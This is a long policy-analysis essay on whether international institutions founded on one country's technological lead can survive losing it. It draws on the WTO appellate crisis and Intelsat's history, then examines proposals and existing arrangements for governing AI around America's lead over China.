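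The United States complained that the judges had imposed obligations members had never negotiated, especially on anti-dumping duties, which countries charge on imports they consider unfairly cheap. It also objected that the body missed its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. Other members shared some of these concerns but did not want to disable the body.

The United States was still one of the largest traders in the world, so this was mainly founder defection. Counting withdrawals can miss this kind of damage, because the United States never had to leave the WTO. Members could have made the WTO's court harder to disable by letting a majority appoint judges or by keeping existing judges in office until they were replaced. But they would still have had no way to make the United States obey judges appointed over its objections.

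### Restraint and exit

An organisation's rules may fail to restrain powerful members if they adjust easily to power, but may drive those members out if they restrain them firmly. Suppose membership brings the founder 20 units of benefit a year, so it will leave or obstruct if it loses more than that under the rules. The other members will join only if the rules restrain the founder enough that it loses at least 8 units. Everyone will accept rules under which the founder loses between 8 and 20 units.

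Suppose the founder declines. The others fear it less and need a restraint of only 4, while the founder has fewer good alternatives and values membership at 25. The range of rules acceptable to both sides widens, so agreement should become easier, although the rules must now restrain the rising states as well. But if the founder stays strong and elects a government that values membership at only 6, no rules satisfy both sides, because the others still need a restraint of at least 8.

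The statistical evidence is mixed on whether strict rules drive members out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals, although they cite another study in which organisations with more authority lost more members. The WTO's experience suggests that a powerful member may prefer to stay and disable the rules that bind it. Other members can then accept weaker rules or keep the strict ones among themselves. The EU, China and others kept rulings binding among themselves by setting up their own arbitration for appeals, which the United States did not join.

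## What happened to Intelsat, a regime founded on a technological lead?

In August 1964 the United States and a group of its allies founded Intelsat to own and run a single system of satellites that would relay telephone calls and television around the world. America was far ahead in the technology. It had launched the first communications satellite in 1958, and Western Europe did not have one until 1974. The American government accepted and followed rules that would reduce its control, but by 2001 Intelsat's members had handed the satellites to a private company.

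### Why America shared its lead

America's motives were largely political. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, explains that Washington wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did and draw them away from their former colonial rulers. A system imposed by the United States would have been poor propaganda. The United States also needed other countries to permit ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

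If the government had done nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own system. AT&T was working on medium-orbit satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A geosynchronous satellite orbits once for each rotation of the Earth and can stay above one place. AT&T's system might have been ready sooner, but most calls ran between America and Europe, so the company had little reason to serve poor countries.

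In 1962 the US Congress passed a law that called for attention to "economically less developed countries" and left American participation to Comsat, a private corporation with shareholders. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

European governments wanted to protect the cable and radio networks that linked them to their colonies, and they feared having no say in the satellite system that might replace those networks. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for access to American know-how and a share in decisions. Gruber's term "go-it-alone power" fits the situation well, because Comsat had ordered the first satellite and raised $200 million from investors before anyone signed the agreement.

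### Control first, renegotiation later

The founding agreement, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), was explicitly temporary. Members divided an estimated cost of $200 million according to quotas, which also set their votes. Comsat had 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. The quotas reflected forecasts of international telephone traffic and of long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which raised the American share.

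Comsat had 61 of the 100 votes, enough to win an ordinary vote alone. But 14 kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, required 73.5 votes, which was 12.5 more than Comsat had. The other members could pass nothing without Comsat, since they had only 39 votes between them. Comsat, in turn, needed the support of at least one European member, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 votes. For some early choices, such as contracts and launches, the number of extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5 if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Those three countries could then supply all the votes Comsat needed, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

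New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but together they could take no more than 17 percent. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6 percent. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 percent, but that would put the floor at 49.9, below the guaranteed majority that the study describes.)

Comsat also managed the system. It recommended designs, chose contractors and signed contracts, but the members' committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. Comsat, a profit-seeking company, held most of the votes on this committee, which supervised it. In an oral history from COMSAT History, Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator in the later talks, called early Intelsat "very much a creature of the United States".

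Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts royalty-free, except those for launchers. America shared its satellite technology but kept control of the rockets. According to Forethought's timeline, from 1965 a presidential directive also prohibited American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat.

In return for accepting all this, the partners got a timetable for negotiating permanent arrangements. The committee had to report on these by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. But the interim rules would stay in force until members agreed on new ones, so a deadlock would have favoured the United States.

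The Intelsat bargain reversed the timing of Ikenberry's, in which the leader gives up gains while it is strong in order to keep more later. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, but American negotiators still accepted less influence later in exchange for control at the start, because they cared most about early decisions such as the choice of orbit. Their partners were willing to wait. The promise of new talks also gave the partners less reason to stall, since they could join at once and bargain again when they were stronger.

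### The 1973 agreement

Members negotiated the permanent rules from February 1969 to May 1971 and based the final draft on a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. INTELSAT's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date. It created a board on which no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much the governor's country used the system. Comsat kept a management contract for six more years and then handed its work to Intelsat's own staff.

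The board could take an important decision if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three governors did, whatever their votes. A member with 40 percent of the votes could block a proposal on its own under the first rule, but it needed three allies to block it under the second. The United States therefore lacked the kind of veto it has in the IMF.

The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat even though the interim rules would have stayed in force without a deal. It probably did so because the system depended on other countries' traffic and ground stations, and because European governments were developing their own satellites. Lipscy uses Intelsat as one test of his theory that institutions adapt more readily when they face competition. In 1973 most of that competition had yet to arrive, so the deadline in the 1964 agreement may have mattered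 as much.

Under the new rules, each member's investment share matched its share of use, and Intelsat recalculated the shares every March. Suppose America's charges for using the satellites rise from 30 to 33 units while everyone else's rise from 70 to 87. The American share falls from 30 percent to 33/120, or 27.5 percent, although Americans are using the satellites more. Comsat loses influence, as a founder whose share of use falls does under any such formula, but members whose shares have grown pay it for the 2.5 points it has lost. If Intelsat's net assets are worth $400 million, Comsat receives $10 million.

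Comsat's share had fallen to 23 percent by 1985, according to Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout* (1985). It was 19 percent in 1996, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a study by Congress's auditors at the GAO. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005) puts it at about 22 percent in 1999.

These figures overstate America's decline within Intelsat. In 1985 roughly half of Intelsat's traffic still began or ended in America, but Comsat paid only for the American half of each connection. Much of the fall came from other countries starting to use satellites. Intelsat had 109 members by then, and a competitor would still have wanted America's traffic most.

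### Who ended the monopoly?

Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system. Under the 1973 rules, members that planned separate international satellites had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid doing it "significant economic harm". Katkin describes this as a veto that Intelsat probably could not enforce. Under the treaty, the assembly of member governments could only make recommendations.

European governments were among the first to use this weakness. Cowhey and Aronson report that Intelsat apparently approved Europe's regional system, Eutelsat, because European telephone ministries said they would otherwise not use satellites at all. Intelsat also approved regional systems for Arab countries and Indonesia. From 1979 Europe had its own launcher, Ariane, so it no longer depended on American rockets.

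Intelsat's prices gave large users another reason to leave. It charged the same for a given service on every route, so busy routes between rich countries subsidised quiet ones. In March 1983 a small American company called Orion asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch a transatlantic satellite for companies' internal communications. In October Intelsat's assembly voted unanimously against the idea.

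In November 1984 President Reagan nevertheless decided that the national interest required separate systems. Two months later, Intelsat adopted a resolution urging members not to help set up rival satellites between America and Europe, and every member except the United States supported it. The commission approved competitors anyway, and one of them, the American company PanAmSat, launched the first rival satellite in 1988.

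This was a mild case of founder defection. The United States could have kept protecting Intelsat's monopoly, but it had opened its domestic telephone market to competition and now wanted the same abroad. It stayed in Intelsat, and its 1962 law had already allowed for additional systems. Its partners had started making exceptions to the single system before the United States did.

Fibre-optic cable would have hurt Intelsat even if Reagan had refused the licences. The first transatlantic fibre cable opened in 1988. By 1996, on American overseas routes, cables carried three times as many ordinary calls as satellites and six times as much traffic on lines leased by private customers. Satellites were still useful for television and for places without cables, but Intelsat had competitors in those markets too. By 1999 it owned 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in geosynchronous orbit.

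Intelsat's competitors complained that it paid no taxes and was immune from lawsuits, but its own managers thought its status was a handicap. The director general told Congress in 1998 that Intelsat had to serve every country, charge without discrimination and seek consensus among 143 members, while its rivals did none of this. Its general counsel had already written in *INTELSAT* (Wear, 1995) that the industry no longer needed the patronage of governments. According to GAO, developing countries resisted change most because they feared losing affordable service.

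Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring Intelsat to privatise. A private company took over the satellites in July 2001, and investors bought it for $5 billion in 2005. Member governments kept a small treaty body, ITSO, to make sure the company kept serving poor and remote countries. A quarter of a century later, ITSO is still trying to protect the orbital positions and frequencies that members acquired before the sale, as its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) describes.

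| Period | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–73 | Comsat ran the system under the interim rules | Kept |
| 1973–79 | Votes followed use, with a cap, and Comsat handed over management | Adapted |
| 1979–2000 | Members, and then the United States, allowed rival systems | The single-system principle ended, but Intelsat kept working |
| Since 2001 | A company owns the satellites and ITSO oversees its public obligations | The shared operator ended, and members kept universal service through contracts |

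Intelsat therefore survived the loss of American control by more than twenty years. But the single system, the main purpose of the original regime, broke down much sooner.

### How far did it succeed?

Forethought judges that early Intelsat broadly achieved what its founders wanted, and offers it as a model for an international AI project. The system covered the world by 1969, five years after the first agreement and in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, did not start until 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

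Intelsat's record on coverage is strong, and Katkin also calls the system highly successful. Its near-monopoly is weaker evidence of members' commitment, because for years the United States controlled the rockets that a Western competitor would have needed.

Forethought's claim about American influence in developing countries is harder to test. Many of these countries joined, and American culture spread widely, but films and music could have spread it without Intelsat. Cowhey and Aronson also found that Intelsat's reliance on large ground stations made it uneconomic to serve many small users in developing countries, some of the people it was meant to reach. Those stations were probably still cheaper than the ones AT&T's moving satellites would have required.

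Forethought's study concentrates on the early years, so it offers more evidence about how to found such an organisation than about how long one lasts. Levy (1975) argued in *INTELSAT* that a single agency could not accommodate all the political interests involved once governments saw what satellites could do. The strains therefore began before both Reagan's decision, nine years later, and the first transatlantic fibre cable, thirteen years later.

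Sharing was also easier with communications satellites than it would be with a technology that determines who wins wars. A country that bypassed Intelsat might get cheaper calls or business for its own companies, but its neighbours had little reason to feel less safe. Armed forces built separate systems for secret communications, and the 1973 agreement exempted satellites used solely for national security. Members could also see what the others were doing, because a commercial satellite needs a launch, a radio frequency and customers.

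Intelsat's members had plenty of time to adjust. They took eight and a half years to replace the interim rules with permanent ones, and when they finished, Western Europe still had no communications satellite of its own.

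## What institutions have been proposed or built around a lead in AI?

Forethought studied Intelsat because it wanted a model for governing AI. Several writers want the United States to found an institution on its AI lead, meaning how far its best systems are ahead of its rivals', in capability or in months. Their proposals differ mainly in what America would give up. Some would have it share money and access to its technology, and others would have it share votes. The most demanding would limit its ability to dominate a rival with AI, or to keep developing AI at all. Governments have so far chosen arrangements that require America to give up much less.

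### Benefits in exchange for rules

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered to share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and later institutions combined such help with limits on weapons. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a similar exchange for AI. Members would hold the most capable AI systems in their countries to common safety standards. The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, for example as cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to models. Members would also try to stop non-members from getting dangerous systems, mainly by withholding chips. They could probably do this, because America and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

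America would accept a real limit under this plan, since its own companies would have to meet the standards. But each government would enforce them at home, subject to inspections and peer review, and the main penalty would be expulsion and the loss of chips. That threat works well against a country that imports chips, but it would work against the United States only if Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines for printing them, were willing to carry it out. O'Keefe also concedes that governments may be lenient with AI projects they consider vital to national security.

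Sharing the benefits is difficult too, because a country that receives chips or a copy of a model could leave the agreement and keep them. America could instead offer access through data centres it controls, but recipients would then have to trust America not to cut them off during an unrelated dispute.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would protect its chip supply, slow its adversaries' access to chips and use even a temporary lead to achieve military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported its strategy. As in O'Keefe's plan, America would offer benefits in return for support, but the coalition's power over everyone else would grow.

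### Shares and votes

William MacAskill also proposes that America share control. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), he outlines an "Intelsat for AGI". He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but includes them so that others can criticise them.

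The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that cooperate, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent to other countries and companies. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Non-members that also stopped would get cheap access to the project's AI, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse AI-related trade with non-members that did not stop.

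With 52 percent of the votes, America could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so America would need the agreement of at least five other founders. The founders' consent could prove the more important condition, because companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only the remaining shares, America would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds.

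A vote cannot stop a government from seizing a data centre on its own territory. MacAskill would therefore put half of the project's data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of all founding countries access to kill switches. If technically possible, each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted models, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. He thinks the United States might accept this in return for money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, and he thinks even a weak threat might work because the United States would still control most decisions.

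The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model relies on company shares instead of a new treaty organisation. AI companies would sell shares worldwide, and even America's rivals could buy them, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The American government could still regulate the companies, but it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom argues mainly that property law is better tested than any institution designed specially for AGI. His model limits America's treatment of the companies more than its use of their technology. A Chinese fund with 20 percent of a company's shares would receive profits but could not stop the Pentagon from buying the company's products, so China might well keep building its own AI.

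### Giving up the power to dominate

In *Coercive Cooperation*, the engineer Eric Drexler suggests using advanced AI to design and build defensive weapons on a huge scale, along with ways to verify that they are only defensive. A country with a temporary lead in AI could use that lead to press a reluctant rival into an arrangement where both build such defences and stop pursuing offensive superiority.

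In Drexler's illustration, each side gets 95 from mutual defence. If one side dominates, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. A country with a probability *p* of winning an arms race can therefore expect 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from racing, which is more than 95 only if *p* is above 97.5 percent. The result depends heavily on the value of victory, which Drexler admits he may have set too low for people who would enjoy crushing an adversary. If victory were worth 300, a 49 percent chance of winning would make the race attractive.

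In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how America could convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. The two researchers, from the institutes GovAI and IAPS, worry that a frightened rival might start a war to prevent America from getting that power. A promise of restraint has to hold after America has become much stronger, but the people in government may change, or may change their minds once domination is possible.

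| Type of commitment | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now as a sign of good faith | An aggressive government would spend it too |
| Instalment cost | A continuing expense that America must pay whatever it does | An aggressive government would pay until it was ready to attack |
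| Reducible cost | Assets that a third party returns only if America keeps its promise | They may be worth less than the gains from domination |
| Foreclosure | AI systems that cannot or will not help with an attack | Developers cannot yet guarantee this, and rivals could not easily check it |

Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals. If it loses 20 in reputation by breaking its promise, it still gains 80 overall. If it has already spent 20 on a sign of good faith, that money is gone whether or not it keeps its promise, so domination still adds 100. To restrain such a government, the penalty for breaking the promise has to be at least 100. This is why Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs are poorly suited to the problem.

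They then list measures America could start on soon. Diplomatic assurances alone are not binding, but they would help governments negotiate firmer commitments and learn whether rivals believe them. AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and the government could audit any use of models without that safeguard. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could give Congress more information about its most secret weapons programmes and promise to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression.

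Congress could also require presidents to consult it before a first strike, including a covert one. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were expected to last more than a week, so it might not have applied to a quick attack by machines. Limits built into AI chips are another option, but they may need several more years of development.

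Patell and Guest consider each of these measures weak alone but think several together might be enough. They also describe three more drastic measures. America could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its word. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. It could also install a mechanism that detects an American first strike and cuts the power to important military data centres. Someone might deceive such mechanisms, and America could secretly build weapons without them. Patell and Guest think America is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today, and they are not sure it should.

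Restraint is most feasible when the rival is uncertain. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance that AI can make domination possible, a 50 percent chance that America would then get this power, and a 40 percent chance that America would use it. The combined risk is 6 percent. If the rival would lose 100 from domination and 5 from a preventive war, it expects to lose 6 by waiting and 5 by attacking. If America's commitments persuade it to lower the 40 percent to 20, it expects to lose only 3 by waiting, and war is no longer worthwhile. A rival that was certain of all three would need far stronger reassurance.

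In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr asks America to give up less. America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. America would also use its new capabilities with restraint, but it would keep investing so as not to fall behind. Mazarr doubts that either country will suddenly be able to dominate the other, because he expects AI to improve in many uneven steps.

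An agreement to halt progress would limit the leader most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one led by America and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and monitor every large group of AI chips. America would stop extending its lead in return for China and everyone else stopping too. Scher and colleagues propose this because they fear people could lose control of superintelligent AI, but they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will.

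### What governments have built

The existing arrangements place almost no limits on the United States.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Limit on American power |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | The United States and partners in the AI supply chain | None that is binding |
| American AI export packages | American companies and foreign buyers | None |
| Chip export controls | The United States, with some allies applying similar rules | None |
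| Network of AI testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | None, since members only share research and testing methods |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, and all UN members in the dialogue | None, since neither can make binding rules |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | China is the sponsor | None unless the United States joins |
| American–Chinese talks | The two governments | A stated limit on autonomous military action |

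The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. By mid-2026 it included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. According to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the United States signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, in November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration sets up five working groups on protecting technology but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed it, although both are essential to making advanced chips.

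In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support groups of companies that sell chips, models and applications abroad as packages, which are meant to spread American AI. If the packages succeed, they could give American AI the same kind of lock-in as the dollar. The same month, CNAS (2025), a Washington research centre, recommended promoting useful AI applications, partly so that other countries would want less top-level computing power of their own. It also recommended safeguards to stop the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking America in computing power.

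Chip controls protect the lead more directly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of the tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, and using chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries. By November 2026 the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had also just restricted chips for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

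The bodies with wider membership have little power. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and a dialogue among governments on how to govern it. A month earlier in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. That organisation could operate in parallel with the American-led groups, but it cannot limit a country that stays outside it. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

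The two governments have nevertheless made some progress. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). According to Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That agreement limits how America may use its AI, but Bessent described no way to check compliance. It also would not protect a rival from the kind of attack that Patell and Guest have in mind, because a president could order one personally.

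### Why a leader might prefer a club

Pax Silica, the export packages and the chip controls all spread or protect an American advantage. Their defenders think this is safer than bargaining that advantage away. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. On this view, a limit that slowed American companies would weaken the country's defences.

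A bargain with a rival also requires verification. O'Keefe admits that nobody knows whether governments can monitor AI development at an acceptable cost, and an American government that kept its promises could lose its lead to a rival that secretly cheated. Allies have less need to check on each other, and a small group can reach agreement faster, as MacAskill notes of Intelsat. Bean acknowledges that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but defends it as the best-placed group available.

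Patell and Guest also warn that a country able to bind itself convincingly may face pressure to accept less reasonable demands. But they argue that restraint serves America's own interests. Even a war that America won against a near-equal would do it great harm, so it has reason to reassure a rival that might otherwise attack. A club that keeps chips from China gives the Chinese government no such reassurance.

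Membership also gives America's partners little protection from America itself. The Commerce Department's November 2026 restrictions affect data centres in other countries, but Washington made the decision alone, and Pax Silica gave those countries' governments no vote. O'Keefe thought that as allies' cooperation on export controls became more important, they might ask for formal procedures to restrain the most powerful members from acting alone.

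## Could a regime built on an AI lead survive the loss of that lead?

Intelsat's founders had about ten years before Western Europe launched its own communications satellite. The founders of a regime built on America's AI lead should expect far less time, because Chinese developers have usually been only months behind.

### How large is the lead?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

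Estimates of the American lead over China in AI varied in 2026. Stanford's annual AI report put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from between 10 and 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Yet by early December, the American company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked 12th.

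Kimi fell in the ranking because Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same model had ranked fourth on the old version. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) thinks the new index exposes a gap that earlier tests missed. A government test from July supports him. British and American testing institutes assessed an earlier Kimi model for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, it scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. Close scores on easier tests are therefore poor evidence about the skills that governments most want to control.

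Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models at intervals, so two models seldom have exactly the same score. Suppose a Chinese model scores 47 in December, and American models scored 45 in March and 50 in June. The Chinese model is nine months behind if we count from the March model and six if we count from the June one. A straight line drawn between the two American scores gives about eight months.

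### Is it growing?

The United States is trying to widen the gap. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres to have a licence to use advanced American chips if they supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Qi recounts that in February Anthropic linked three Chinese companies to about 24,000 accounts that had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as both routes narrow, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

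American progress has also sped up. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including all developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

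This could widen or narrow the lead, depending on who shares in it. Suppose each side improves by 1 unit a month and China is 7 units, or seven months, behind. If both sides double their speed, the gap is still 7 units, but China now covers it in three and a half months. If only America doubles its speed, the gap after a year is 19 units. China's best model would then match an American one from nine and a half months earlier, so the lead measured in months would have grown by only two and a half, although the gap in capability had almost tripled.

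Two LessWrong writers doubt that the acceleration will compound. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks OpenAI's jump came from two years of delayed research arriving in one model. nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) notes that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suspects that both companies made the same one-off change at different times. If so, Chinese developers might get the same boost later, and the gap would close again.

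### Three ways to lose it

Rivals could catch up with America. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against dozens of strong Chinese ones, so a setback at one Chinese company would not protect the American lead for long. If that lead disappeared, America would still be very capable, but it could not make the rules work without China.

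The technology could instead spread to everyone. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and Froman and McGuire (2026) describe it as the best open-weight model in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. They are also much cheaper to use, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models. If this continues, America will have little to offer other countries or withhold from them, and a treaty among a few governments won't cover many of the people who can use the technology.

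Finally, another state, most likely China, could pull ahead. America would then need the kind of protection it had been asked to give others, and China would have to decide whether to keep rules it did not write.

### Testing the conditions

Ikenberry's bargain begins with a windfall of power that other states recognise. In 1945 they could see America's windfall in ruined cities and in their own need for dollars. Today America's partners can see that they need its chips, but China has less reason to accept that it has lost anything lasting. Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect any American advantage to be temporary. Much of the evidence is also secret; METR says Anthropic redacted most of what it found most informative. According to *Before parity* in China Books Review, if the precedent of nuclear weapons holds, serious talks about control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable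 systems. The American advantage is therefore real enough to attract partners, but probably too brief and too disputed to make China accept American terms.

Self-binding is harder when private companies hold much of the lead. In 1962 Congress could entrust America's part in satellites to one new corporation. Now several rival companies make the important decisions, and some are discussing limits among themselves. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer adopt common limits, based partly on how well its models predict text. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in reply, but pointed out that the measure leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and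 write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linking the idea to safety pledges that companies had made under a White House accord. Such limits might slow everyone down, but they would not give foreign governments any rights.

Patell and Guest argue that the distinction between companies and the state matters less than it seems, because the government can buy what the companies make. Rivals may also assume that the two work together. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system as a sign of American state power. Rivals could therefore hold Washington responsible for companies it only partly controls. Earlier in 2026, the US government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over military use of the company's models.

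Washington's own conduct is also a problem. The month Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the new chip rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for certain buyers with American headquarters. BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, said it was meant to stop buyers from getting round existing controls. The concern may be justified, but other partners will notice that the declaration did little to protect Singapore.

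The parts of the regime that members could keep for themselves are more likely to survive. Britain's testing institute helped to assess a Chinese model's hacking ability, and it would still have that skill if America fell behind. Incident reports and agreed ways of describing dangerous capabilities would also remain useful. These are general assets in Wallander's sense, but in AI they go out of date quickly, and a standard without staff to revise it might be worthless in two years. Inspectors also need access, and METR could study Anthropic from the inside only because the company let it in. A member that merely buys American chips or rents American models keeps very little once the supply stops.

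A small group of countries could afford monitoring, though it could not replace the leader's models. Amazon, Google and Meta invested about $257 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to figures in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. A thousand assessments of that size would take about 530 people a year, which Britain, Japan and Germany could easily pay for between them. They would still have to find people with the right skills, and they could not inspect a data centre if its owner refused to let them in.

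A newcomer's reasons to stay depend on what the regime does. China gains nothing from a regime that exists to deny it chips, and it has the means to retaliate. CSIS reports that China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of all rare earths. It might value a regime that provided warnings about dangerous systems and some knowledge of what American companies are building. China Books Review proposes a rule that could suit both countries. When a new model is far more capable than existing ones, the country that developed it would observe a pause so that others could repair their defences, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. The promise requires nothing of China while it is behind, so signing would be only weak evidence that it would comply later.

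### How much time is there?

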